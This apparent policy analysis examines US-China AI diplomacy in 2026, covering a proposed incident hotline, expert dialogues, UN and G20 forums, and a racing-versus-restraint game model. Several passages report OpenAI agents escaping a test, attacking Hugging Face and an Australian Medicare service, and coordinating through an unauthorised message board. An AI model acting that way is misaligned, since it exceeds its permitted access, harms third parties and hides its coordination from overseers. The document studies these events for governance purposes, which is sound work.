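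If Washington had decided to report the July incident, its message could have said when the models got out, that OpenAI had stopped them, and which signs of intrusion Chinese network operators should look for. Chinese specialists could then have searched their systems for those signs. If they found any, they would have had an explanation other than an attack by the American government; otherwise, they could have acknowledged the message and taken no further action.

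Washington would have lost little by sending a private warning. The incident was embarrassing, but OpenAI disclosed it publicly the same month, and commentators in China blamed American recklessness anyway. A warning would have brought the embarrassment forward by days or, at most, a few weeks. It might also have given Beijing an early look at what the models could do, although Washington could have left out how they did it. In return, Washington would have set an example and had a stronger claim to a warning from Beijing next time.

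Beijing would have gained a head start on searching its networks and given up almost nothing. If the models had escaped from a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese state, which controls the press, might have been able to keep the accident quiet. A Chinese warning could therefore give away a secret, while an American one mostly speeds up news that a company or journalist will publish. The same duty to warn would put more pressure on Beijing than on Washington.

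The July case also suggests that a hotline should let each government ask whether an attack came from the other country's models. Bessent's channel is for one government to warn the other about its own models, but a victim may discover an attack first, as Hugging Face did. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have needed to ask Washington about the attack. American officials could then have asked their companies, and OpenAI might have recognised its own test sooner.

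### False alarms, silence, secrets and show

If officials report every odd event, their counterparts will soon stop paying attention. A shared list of behaviours worth reporting would help, as would labels that separate suspicions from confirmed accidents. False reassurance is more dangerous than over-reporting, because a government could attack on purpose and then blame a faulty model. No message can rule that out, but the sender can include details that the recipient can check. If Washington says a US company will shut down its model at noon and the intrusion stops at noon, Beijing at least knows the Americans can end it. Officials in Beijing should still keep their own defences running while they read the message.

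A lack of reply would matter less for a written warning than for a phone call. The American defence secretary needed his counterpart on the line in 2023, but a network operator can act on a list of warning signs even if nobody replies. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based line that lets an official confirm receipt without giving a formal answer. A junior officer could do this while the leaders deliberate. The suggestion does not help when Beijing has something to report, because a voluntary channel can't make either government disclose an incident. The people on the Chinese side who wanted rules for a failure to report had noticed this gap.

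Both sides can reasonably worry about revealing secrets. Beijing, too, can read Chow's report that former American officials favour the talks for the insight they offer. Limiting each message to what happened and what the recipient should do would protect most of the secrets that matter. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests starting with small technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries would not need to trust each other first, because the mechanism is based on shared vulnerabilities. He is right about warnings that the recipient can check, but believing a claim that an attack was unintended still requires some trust.

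Many sceptics suspect that the channel is mainly for display, and the record of earlier crisis lines supports them. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing often negotiates new lines after a confrontation, to repair the relationship, and then leaves them unused in the next one. They call the American announcements a ritual too. But even a line that both leaders wanted for show could become useful once officials have exchanged names and agreed on wording, and keeping it open would cost little.

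The governments could answer the sceptics without waiting for a disaster by naming the officials at each end of the hotline and rehearsing with an incident that is already public. They could use OpenAI's accident in Australia, since neither side would have to reveal anything new. The rehearsal would quickly show whether they agree that the accident was worth reporting.

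## What do unofficial dialogues between experts add?

Scholars from the two countries could practise responding to an AI accident before their governments agree on who answers the hotline. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, suggested joint or parallel exercises of this kind in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Groups like hers have supplied definitions and proposals that officials could use, but there is little public evidence that any of them changed a government's policy.

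### How the meetings work

Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. The one that Brookings and CISS run on AI and national security began in October 2019 and had met 14 times by June 2026. Each side has published research reports, including three on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Members of both delegations also contributed to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

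Most participants are scholars or former officials. Hass and Edelman, who attend for Brookings, have both worked in government, and Fu Ying, who leads CISS, was a vice foreign minister. The funding is less clear. Brookings credits "a diverse array of funders" for its work in general, and Tsinghua is a state university, so Beijing presumably pays some of the Chinese side's costs.

Edelman told Brookings that the meetings are useful partly because serving officials don't have time to sit through 100 hours of discussion or write a 50-page study of every question. They rely on outsiders to do this and take what they need. In China, experts have a more direct route to policymakers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main conduits for policy ideas who often advise senior leaders. Xue Lan of Tsinghua,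 for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

Chinese scholars know where to take a proposal on military AI because the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI. The US government divides that responsibility among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. But the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier lead the current talks, and neither is an obvious person to send a paper on nuclear command.

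### Did the dialogue prepare the nuclear pledge?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the largest claim for the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, crediting five years of discussions with laying the groundwork for the Lima pledge. It names no document, briefing or official to support this.

The dialogue began five years before Lima, so it could have contributed to the pledge, but there are other possible explanations. Washington had already made the promise alone, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who also write for Brookings, think neither government needed persuading. AI Safety in China credits the official Geneva meeting with producing the pledge, and Kimmel mentions a 2024 working group between the governments on nuclear command and control.

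The dialogue may have helped in a smaller way. The change in Lima was that Beijing stated publicly what it already seemed to practise. Chinese scholars who had discussed the subject with Americans for years could have assured their own officials that the wording was not a trap, and Fu Ying would have known whom to tell. Confirming that this happened would take a memo, an early draft or a negotiator's recollection.

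### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is one of the main conveners. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records four meetings with published statements:

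- Oxford, 2023: a call for coordinated global action on AI safety
- Beijing, 2024: recommended red lines for AI development
- Venice, 2024: a statement that AI safety is a "global public good"
- Shanghai, July 2025: a warning about misaligned AI

The Beijing red lines would prohibit, among other things, AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement added a way to apply them, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a model would not cross the lines. Countries could enforce global standards by making market access depend on compliance.

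Neither government appears to have adopted these rules, and Trump's refusal to slow American companies is hard to reconcile with them. It is more plausible that they influenced Chinese researchers. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models in 2025, it also used red lines and looked for self-replication and deception. But American companies had been testing for similar behaviour, so the laboratory could have borrowed from those companies instead.

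Similar wording can also mislead. Xi said after Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, which sounds much like the scientists' statements, but the official Chinese wording came first. Singer and colleagues found the same demand in a Chinese document on AI ethics from 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published the document and later signed two of the IDAIS statements.

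Singer and colleagues draw on dozens of interviews to trace one case of influence in more detail. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, comments by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark led several Chinese panellists to welcome the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute, like those in Britain and the United States. Several Chinese institutions then seemed to compete for the role, and CnAISDA, the network that now represents China in such discussions, appeared in February 2025. Because this account includes people and events as well as dates, it is better evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts.

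Even so, the conference was not the only cause. Chinese scientists and officials had met the founders of the British and American institutes at an official event, the 2023 Bletchley summit. The government probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. When Singer and colleagues wrote, the network did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, though some of its members ran their own tests.

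### Nuclear-style safeguards, September 2026

Two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published new proposals about a week before Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, compares the proposals to older arms control measures.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She reasoned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell that this had happened.

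Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried about a chain of automatic responses in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

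Under either rule about nuclear command, a human could still order the cyberattack, and the victim would have trouble telling whether a person or a program had started it. The rules would therefore do more to stop a country's own software from starting a war than to reassure the country under attack. That would still be worthwhile, because the accident Jiang describes could happen without anyone making a hostile decision.

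Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term for different amounts of autonomy. Bessent later gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding, which showed why a shared definition was needed.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The leaders did announce an incident channel within about two weeks of their publication, but Ruhl had proposed an AI hotline in 2024, and in May 2026 Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. Because so many people had recommended the idea, nobody can credit the channel to any one of them.

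The danger from non-state actors is a similar case. Brookings essays from February 2026 urged the two countries to coordinate against it, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026). Bessent announced a protocol on the subject three months later, but Mythos had already alarmed the Treasury by then, so he had little need of the essays to learn about the problem.

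The match is closer on the Chinese side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recommended that the two countries work on classifying AI risks, Xiao wanted channels for reporting incidents, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan insisted that global rules include developing countries. All three had published by June, and in the autumn the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian listed almost the same three directions for the November talks. The scholars may have persuaded officials. But Chinese scholars also write with official priorities in mind, so they may have been repeating ideas officials already held. The order of publication isn't enough to tell which happened.

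### Whose views are they?

Sceptics have reason to suspect that Chinese participants say what the Party has approved. According to Singer and colleagues, the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national aims.

Companies also face limits. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that 10 of the 17 Chinese companies that signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to a set of official safety standards. Sample test questions marketed as a supplement to these standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. An engineer at one of these companies may sincerely fear losing control of a model but could not easily discuss with foreigners how much control the Party should have over it.

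AI Safety in China replies that the experts' views are not official policy, although they help shape the domestic debate. Some experts do criticise Beijing gently. Just before the September talks, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the official dialogue. If a participant does speak with Beijing's approval, an American listener learns what Beijing is willing to have said, which is useful as long as the listener does not mistake it for the participant's own view.

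American participants have the opposite problem, since their government may not share their views. Edelman admits that he and his colleagues "are not the government" and says that unofficial talks can never have more access than official ones, but he hopes they contribute better ideas. A Chinese scholar who spends days with worried American experts could easily overestimate how much their worries matter to an administration whose president has called fears about AI a hoax.

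This may partly explain why the participants in unofficial dialogues Kimmel polled were more hopeful about official talks than the former negotiators were. Kimmel wants officials to spend more time around these meetings and AI safety specialists to adapt their message for officials worn out by years of failed talks with China.

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups know most about frontier models, while governments make policy and manage crises. Unofficial dialogues can bring some of that knowledge to officials, but they cannot give the experts authority over policy. She thinks the main obstacles to official progress are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology limits just before a round of talks, but Washington introduced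 such measures before Shenzhen.

### What experts might give away

In the spring of 2026 a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, and the company refused. Semafor credits the story to the New York Times, and MacCarthy and Schonander write that Dario Amodei himself turned the request down. Anthropic was then letting selected organisations use the model to secure their software. That programme had no Chinese institution among its original members, and it has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

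The request does not prove that the think tank wanted to steal anything. Chinese institutions also have software to protect, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to the model might help protect it. But the think tank could also have used the model to find flaws in other people's software, or copied some of its abilities through distillation. Anthropic could not have checked how the think tank used the model's answers, so its refusal was reasonable even if the request was innocent.

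Conversation gives away less than access to a model, but it can still reveal secrets. Suppose an American engineer explains how her company tests its models for hacking ability and mentions which of five methods worked. A Chinese engineer could save months by skipping the other four. Senator Blumenthal's fear of intellectual property theft concerned official talks, but company engineers at an unofficial meeting would know more trade secrets than most diplomats.

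Organisers can reduce this risk through their choice of subject. A glossary or a list of red lines reveals little, since the participants write it for publication. Discussing test methods requires more care. Experts could follow the limits that Singer proposed for official exchanges, although no one could enforce them in informal conversation.

Xiao is more concerned about the participants. She says American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and wants them to use virtual platforms or meet in third countries. She argues that they should be able to attend without fearing that it will make later travel harder or get their employers into trouble with regulators. A neutral venue would make it easier to meet, but governments could still punish participants after they return home.

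### A remark about the Soviet Union

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met Party advisers, national security strategists and heads of AI laboratories in China shortly before the May summit. At one meeting in Beijing, he said that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," as Beall recounts in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

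The reply suggests that at least one well-placed person in Beijing thinks arms control weakened the side that accepted it. This is consistent with the Chinese military writings that McGuire cites. But Beall does not name the speaker or say what else he said, and the remark could have been a joke or a debating point. No Chinese source has confirmed it, and one person's remark cannot show what Xi thinks.

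Beall was also arguing that Trump should tighten export controls while cooperating on a narrow set of AI dangers, and he concluded from his trip that Trump's approach was working. His advocacy is a reason to discount his general impression of the Chinese mood. The Soviet remark is a little more credible because it doesn't support his case that Beijing would accept limited coordination.

He also noticed that the people he met raised their complaints in the same order, beginning with export controls, then limits on renting computing power, then American blacklists of Chinese companies. They asked to talk about managing risk only afterwards. Independent experts would probably not all choose that order by chance, so some of them may have been working from shared talking points, which would support the sceptics' view.

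Private accounts are more credible when people with different aims report the same thing. Edelman, who wants more dialogue, has heard Chinese participants worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, likewise says that proposals against AI misuse in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry are likely to have the best chance with Chinese authorities.

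The accounts differ on loss of control. Beall says that many of the people he met understood the threat from runaway AI, while the Asia Society thinks proposals about it are unlikely to get far because Chinese regulators still care mostly about political content. That forecast looks somewhat too pessimistic, given Xi's mention of the danger at the same conference and the *Qiushi* essay in November. An American negotiator could reasonably open with biological misuse and ask to see a Chinese test for self-replication before relying on anything said in private about runaway models.

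## Do multilateral forums address the risks or the rivalry?

Three days after Bessent and He Lifeng discussed an incident channel in New York, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at the UN Security Council in the same city and sounded much further apart. Kratsios said that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an assessment from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

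The two countries cooperated more in multilateral forums in 2023 and 2024, when they signed the same declaration on AI risk and supported each other's UN resolutions. But those texts required little of either government. Since then, Washington has turned against global rules for AI, and both governments have been recruiting other countries to their own projects.

### Bletchley and the first shared warning

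In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure to control them. It describes the danger more plainly than any other statement that both Washington and Beijing have signed.

The signatories promised to study the problem together, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise him.

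China secured a place at a meeting that some British politicians had not wanted it to attend. The United States gained broad support for taking frontier risks seriously but kept the practical work at home, announcing its own AI safety institute, the forerunner of CAISI, the same week.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part but did not sign. That September, China also declined to endorse the text from the second summit on military AI, although it had endorsed a vaguer one at the first.

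### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States wrote it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, said the aim was to "build international consensus on a shared approach" to AI, according to an Associated Press caption in the Dumas Clarion (2024). The resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI in civilian uses and for help to poorer countries.

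In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. The United States was among its more than 140 co-sponsors, although the text called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Beijing can quote against export controls. Washington did not loosen those controls.

Assembly resolutions are not binding, and these two were mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Each government gained standing with a different audience. When Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI that December, Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for the first resolution (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). China could present itself as the advocate of the Global South, the developing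 countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By supporting each other's resolutions, the two governments showed that they could agree on wording in public, but not that either would have accepted a limit.

### Paris, where only China signed

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign, three weeks after Trump took office. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

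The statement Washington refused to sign contained little about extreme risks, and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text was too vague about global governance and national security. By refusing, Washington avoided constraints on its policy and showed AI companies what to expect from the new administration. Beijing gave up nothing by signing and looked like the more cooperative power.

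Between Bletchley and Paris, governments moved the agenda from catastrophic harm to access and development. The change of president in Washington explains only part of this, because the 2024 resolutions already had the same emphasis. Britain had invited a small group of countries to Bletchley to discuss frontier models. Most governments do not have companies that build such models, so a wider meeting will naturally spend more time on how to obtain AI than on how to restrain it.

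### What China offers in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai a year later to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Roytburg noted that no major Western democracy joined.

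Members get a say in a new organisation and a closer relationship with China. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If China divided them evenly among the 134 countries of the G77, the main group of developing states at the UN, each would get seven or eight places a year, enough to help a small ministry but not to create a national AI industry. Most of these countries would probably gain more from Chinese open-weight models, which they can download without joining the organisation.

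The founding agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Neither that report nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions any duty to test models, report accidents or hold back a dangerous release. WAICO is less than five months old and could still add such duties. But of the founders named above, only China has companies near the frontier, so any safety rules would mostly restrict Chinese developers, and WAICO can do little about an American model that escapes.

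China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Beijing says it wants the UN to be the main channel. These aims are formally compatible, since the WAICO agreement upholds the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He also warned in his Shanghai speech that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. In practice, Beijing now has two venues, and it has far more influence in WAICO, which it founded.

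### What Washington offers

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI among friendly countries. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). WAICO competes with Pax Silica. Li Qiang proposed it five months before Pax Silica existed, though the Center for American Progress calls it Beijing's answer to Pax Silica.

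Washington offers the group's members practical projects, such as a "Foundry School", and a role in the supply chain behind American AI. It does not treat the group as a safety forum. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, told partners that "there's no ceiling to technology", and IANS reports that the administration sees AI as a source of growth rather than something to constrain.

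In November ten countries, including the United States, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, says it aims to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its most obvious target is China. Better protection might keep criminals from getting a stolen model, but it would not help a developer control its own model.

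Signing the San Francisco declaration does not guarantee access to American chips either. Singapore signed it, and the same week Washington's remote-access rule began to require licences for advanced chips going there. The rule also covers Indonesia and Brazil, which had joined WAICO.

### A consensus against new rules

The Carolina Principles are the only American project of 2026 that China has accepted. Ministers from the G20, the group of large economies, adopted them in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September. Under the principles, governments should fund basic research, help companies bring discoveries to market and encourage "trusted adoption", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). They should rely on existing rules for each industry and write new ones only for novel problems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said getting all 20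 countries to agree had taken "an enormous amount of work".

The principles bind members very loosely. Kratsios said countries would not have to harmonise their laws or standardise their regulators (Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

In *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》*, the Taiwanese commentator 陳 (2026) suggests that China signed the Carolina Principles because it already regulates AI through existing bodies, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration, so the principles would not force it to change. Signing also kept China from being the only objector and left the European Union, which prefers detailed AI laws, more isolated. 陳 adds that some developing countries thought the principles' emphasis on intellectual property and supply chains favoured the countries that already dominate chips and advanced models.

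The commentator doesn't cite any Chinese official, but the explanation is plausible and fits what followed. Beijing evidently thought the text was harmless enough to sign, but still found it useful to criticise. Nine days after the meeting, the state-run portal China.com.cn published an article whose headline said that the principles concealed selfish American calculations.

Washington and Beijing can therefore agree in multilateral forums when the agreement is to do less. The Center for American Progress reads the exception for novel problems more hopefully, since a model that resists its developers would surely be one. But the exception only permits a government to act, and nobody at Chapel Hill promised to do so.

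### The Security Council, 23 September

France called the Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation says this was its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that humans could lose control of them.

The day before, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but nearly all of the four outside speakers at the Council asked for some kind of international arrangement.

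- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to start with a rule every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, common standards for testing models, and a global system for warning of incidents.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.
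- Yoshua Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to disclose incidents and share the full record of what their AI agents had done.

Delangue also made the case for open models. According to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against his company's systems in July. When his staff asked closed frontier models for help, the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked his staff, so they turned to the Chinese model GLM 5.2. He concluded that the biggest risk is "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else.

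His experience is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. But an attacker can use the same model for the same reason, and one successful defence can't show which side gains more. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, because its business is hosting them. His proposal on disclosure is easier to support, because it would help investigators whether the model was open or closed.

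Kratsios replied for Washington that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or build new global structures. He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. Fu Cong defended every country's right to choose its own technology and warned against exclusive "small circles", according to Xinhua. He praised open source and invited more countries to join WAICO.

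Both men were competing for the same listeners, but Fu also made some proposals about risk. He asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, action against terrorists who misuse AI, and final human authority over its military use. Washington had just proposed a version of the emergency cooperation to Beijing, but it rejected, or at least declined to support, a global form. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because with a single partner Washington can decide case by case what to reveal, whereas a UN system would bring in many other governments and might lead to rules.

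The meeting was a briefing and does not appear to have produced a resolution, which either the United States or China could have vetoed. Smaller members have sometimes acted without them. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

### Pakistan's warning

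Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". He said slowing frontier development would widen existing gaps if a few countries set the pace and held others back with restrictions, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

If Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody should train a model with more computing power than their best companies now use, American and Chinese companies would keep what they had. A Pakistani company that wanted to build its own model would still need chips, and the two powers would have a new reason to deny it those chips. States without nuclear weapons have long objected to a similar imbalance in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their bombs.

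Dar's warning also suits Beijing. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, and Roytburg read the remark as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. But Dar went further than Beijing by saying that humans must stay in charge of "limiting the speed and nature" of AI's future capabilities, as Geo News paraphrased him. He objected to a "handful of companies or capitals" making that decision alone, not to slowing down itself.

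### What other countries want

A country can agree with Dar about the decision and still side with Washington on supply chains, or the reverse. Third countries have at least three interests that neither camp fully serves.

Countries other than the US and China want protection from accidents that start elsewhere. Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI intrusion into the Medicare statistics service on the day of the Council meeting. Australia belongs to Pax Silica and is a close American ally, but it would not have received a warning through the planned US-China incident channel. An accident could do more harm in a poor country, which may have only a few specialists to find and remove an intruder.

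They also want AI they can afford and rely on. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. By September, Chinese models processed about two-thirds of the text for OpenRouter's customers in the Global South. These customers are not typical of all users, so the figure is only a rough guide.

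A health ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers can keep patients' data at home, and no foreign government can switch the model off. The ministry would have noticed when Anthropic suspended two models in June. But if researchers find that its model gives dangerous advice, the ministry may have to find out about the fault and fix it on its own.

The rivalry gives such countries some bargaining power. They can ask China for training and the United States for data centres, and they have little reason to want a settlement between the two that raises prices. This makes them uncertain allies for anyone who wants strict limits on frontier models. Yet many of them are worried about AI. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. Liberia's ambassador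 warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe.

### Whether more countries make agreement easier

Other countries help most by providing evidence. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and as the Assembly's session opened in September 2026, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The brief explained that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A Chinese official can cite that account without having to trust an American company or the White House. The panel could also give both sides a definition of loss of control to cite, by listing the behaviours that qualify. American and Chinese negotiators have not produced such a list in public.

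In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and lost by 117 votes to 2. The panel can work without American approval, but it needs information from American companies, and no UN body can compel them to provide it. In 2025 Newsday quoted a specialist who thought the UN's new AI bodies would be "mostly powerless". A lack of power matters less for a scientific panel than for a regulator, because a government can use a sound explanation of an accident even if the panel cannot enforce anything.

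Wider forums make bargaining harder. Negotiators in a closed room can admit an error or accept a rival's wording. At the Council, Kratsios and Fu spoke to countries they hoped to attract, so neither would have gained much by conceding a point. Fu returned to the theme in another Council debate on 24 November, five days after Washington's new chip rule took effect. He objected to "erecting technological barriers" and "inciting bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

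The two governments still announced their incident channel two days after their quarrel in September. There is no sign that the Council helped them agree on it, since Bessent had proposed it before the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation thinks that the narrow US-China deal and the coalitions might eventually be brought together in UN processes open to all member states. That could be fairly simple for incident warnings if Washington and Beijing agreed to pass them on to any country whose networks were at risk, but they have not said whether they would.

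Britain plans a more ambitious attempt when it leads the G20 in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that it will seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and Indonesia, but it works by consensus, so either Trump or Xi could block the plan.

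## Which agreements could hold between rivals who distrust each other?

The US and China both say they fear AI accidents, whether they meet alone or with the rest of the G20, and both would be safer if both were careful. A simple model shows why shared danger may not make either country careful, and what else might.

### A race that leaves both worse off

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back, for instance by keeping a new model off the market until it passes safety tests. Each gets 3 points if both hold back, but only 1 if both race, since they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If either country races, both also lose L points, where L is the harm they expect, on average, from accidents and misuse.

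| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US −L, China 4 − L |
| **US races** | US 4 − L, China −L | US 1 − L, China 1 − L |

When L is 0.4 and Beijing holds back, Washington gets 3 by also holding back and 3.6 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington gets −0.4 by holding back and 0.6 by racing. Washington does better by racing in both cases, and Beijing faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 0.6 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

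Because the danger falls on both countries, whoever causes it, it doesn't change the outcome. If Washington held back alone, it would give up its chance to lead and still suffer the accidents that China caused by racing. This holds for any L below 1.

When L is above 1, trust begins to matter. With L at 2, racing against a restrained rival brings only 2 points, so Washington would rather hold back if it expects Beijing to do so, but it still does better by racing if it expects Beijing to race. Restraint is the better choice when Washington thinks Beijing's probability of holding back is greater than 1/L. This threshold is 50 percent when L is 2 and 25 percent when L is 4.

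People who disagree about cooperation with China often disagree about these quantities. When Bessent says that "nothing else would matter" if China won, he treats the prize for racing alone as far larger than the shared danger. The AI company employees who asked for a way to slow development evidently think L is high.

### Adding a chance of detection

Now suppose the two countries agree to hold back and each watches the other. With probability d, a country discovers early that its rival is cheating and starts racing as well, which leaves both with 1 − L. Otherwise the cheat gets 4 − L. On average, a cheat can expect:

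(1 − d)(4 − L) + d(1 − L) = 4 − L − 3d

Holding back brings 3, so it is the better choice when the chance of detection, d, is greater than (1 − L)/3. With L at 0.4, a detection chance above 20 percent is enough, so each side can deter cheating without being sure of catching it.

Detection also protects the honest side by letting it respond before it falls far behind, so that side needs less trust to begin with. With L at 0.4 and d just above 20 percent, Washington would have to be almost certain that Beijing meant to comply in order to hold back. If d were 50 percent, Washington could hold back even if it thought the chance of Chinese compliance was only about 36 percent.

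The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, d would have to exceed 73 percent. Someone who thinks the winner of the AI race takes everything will want inspections that catch nearly every violation.

The model also leaves out companies and other countries, and it ignores false alarms, which could end an agreement that nobody had broken. The two governments may put very different values on L. Real governments choose repeatedly, which helps an agreement hold because cheating today risks losing cooperation later. The model assumes that cheating is detected early. If Washington found a secret Chinese training run only after the AI system was finished, it would be too late to take away the advantage.

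### Cheap promises and costly steps

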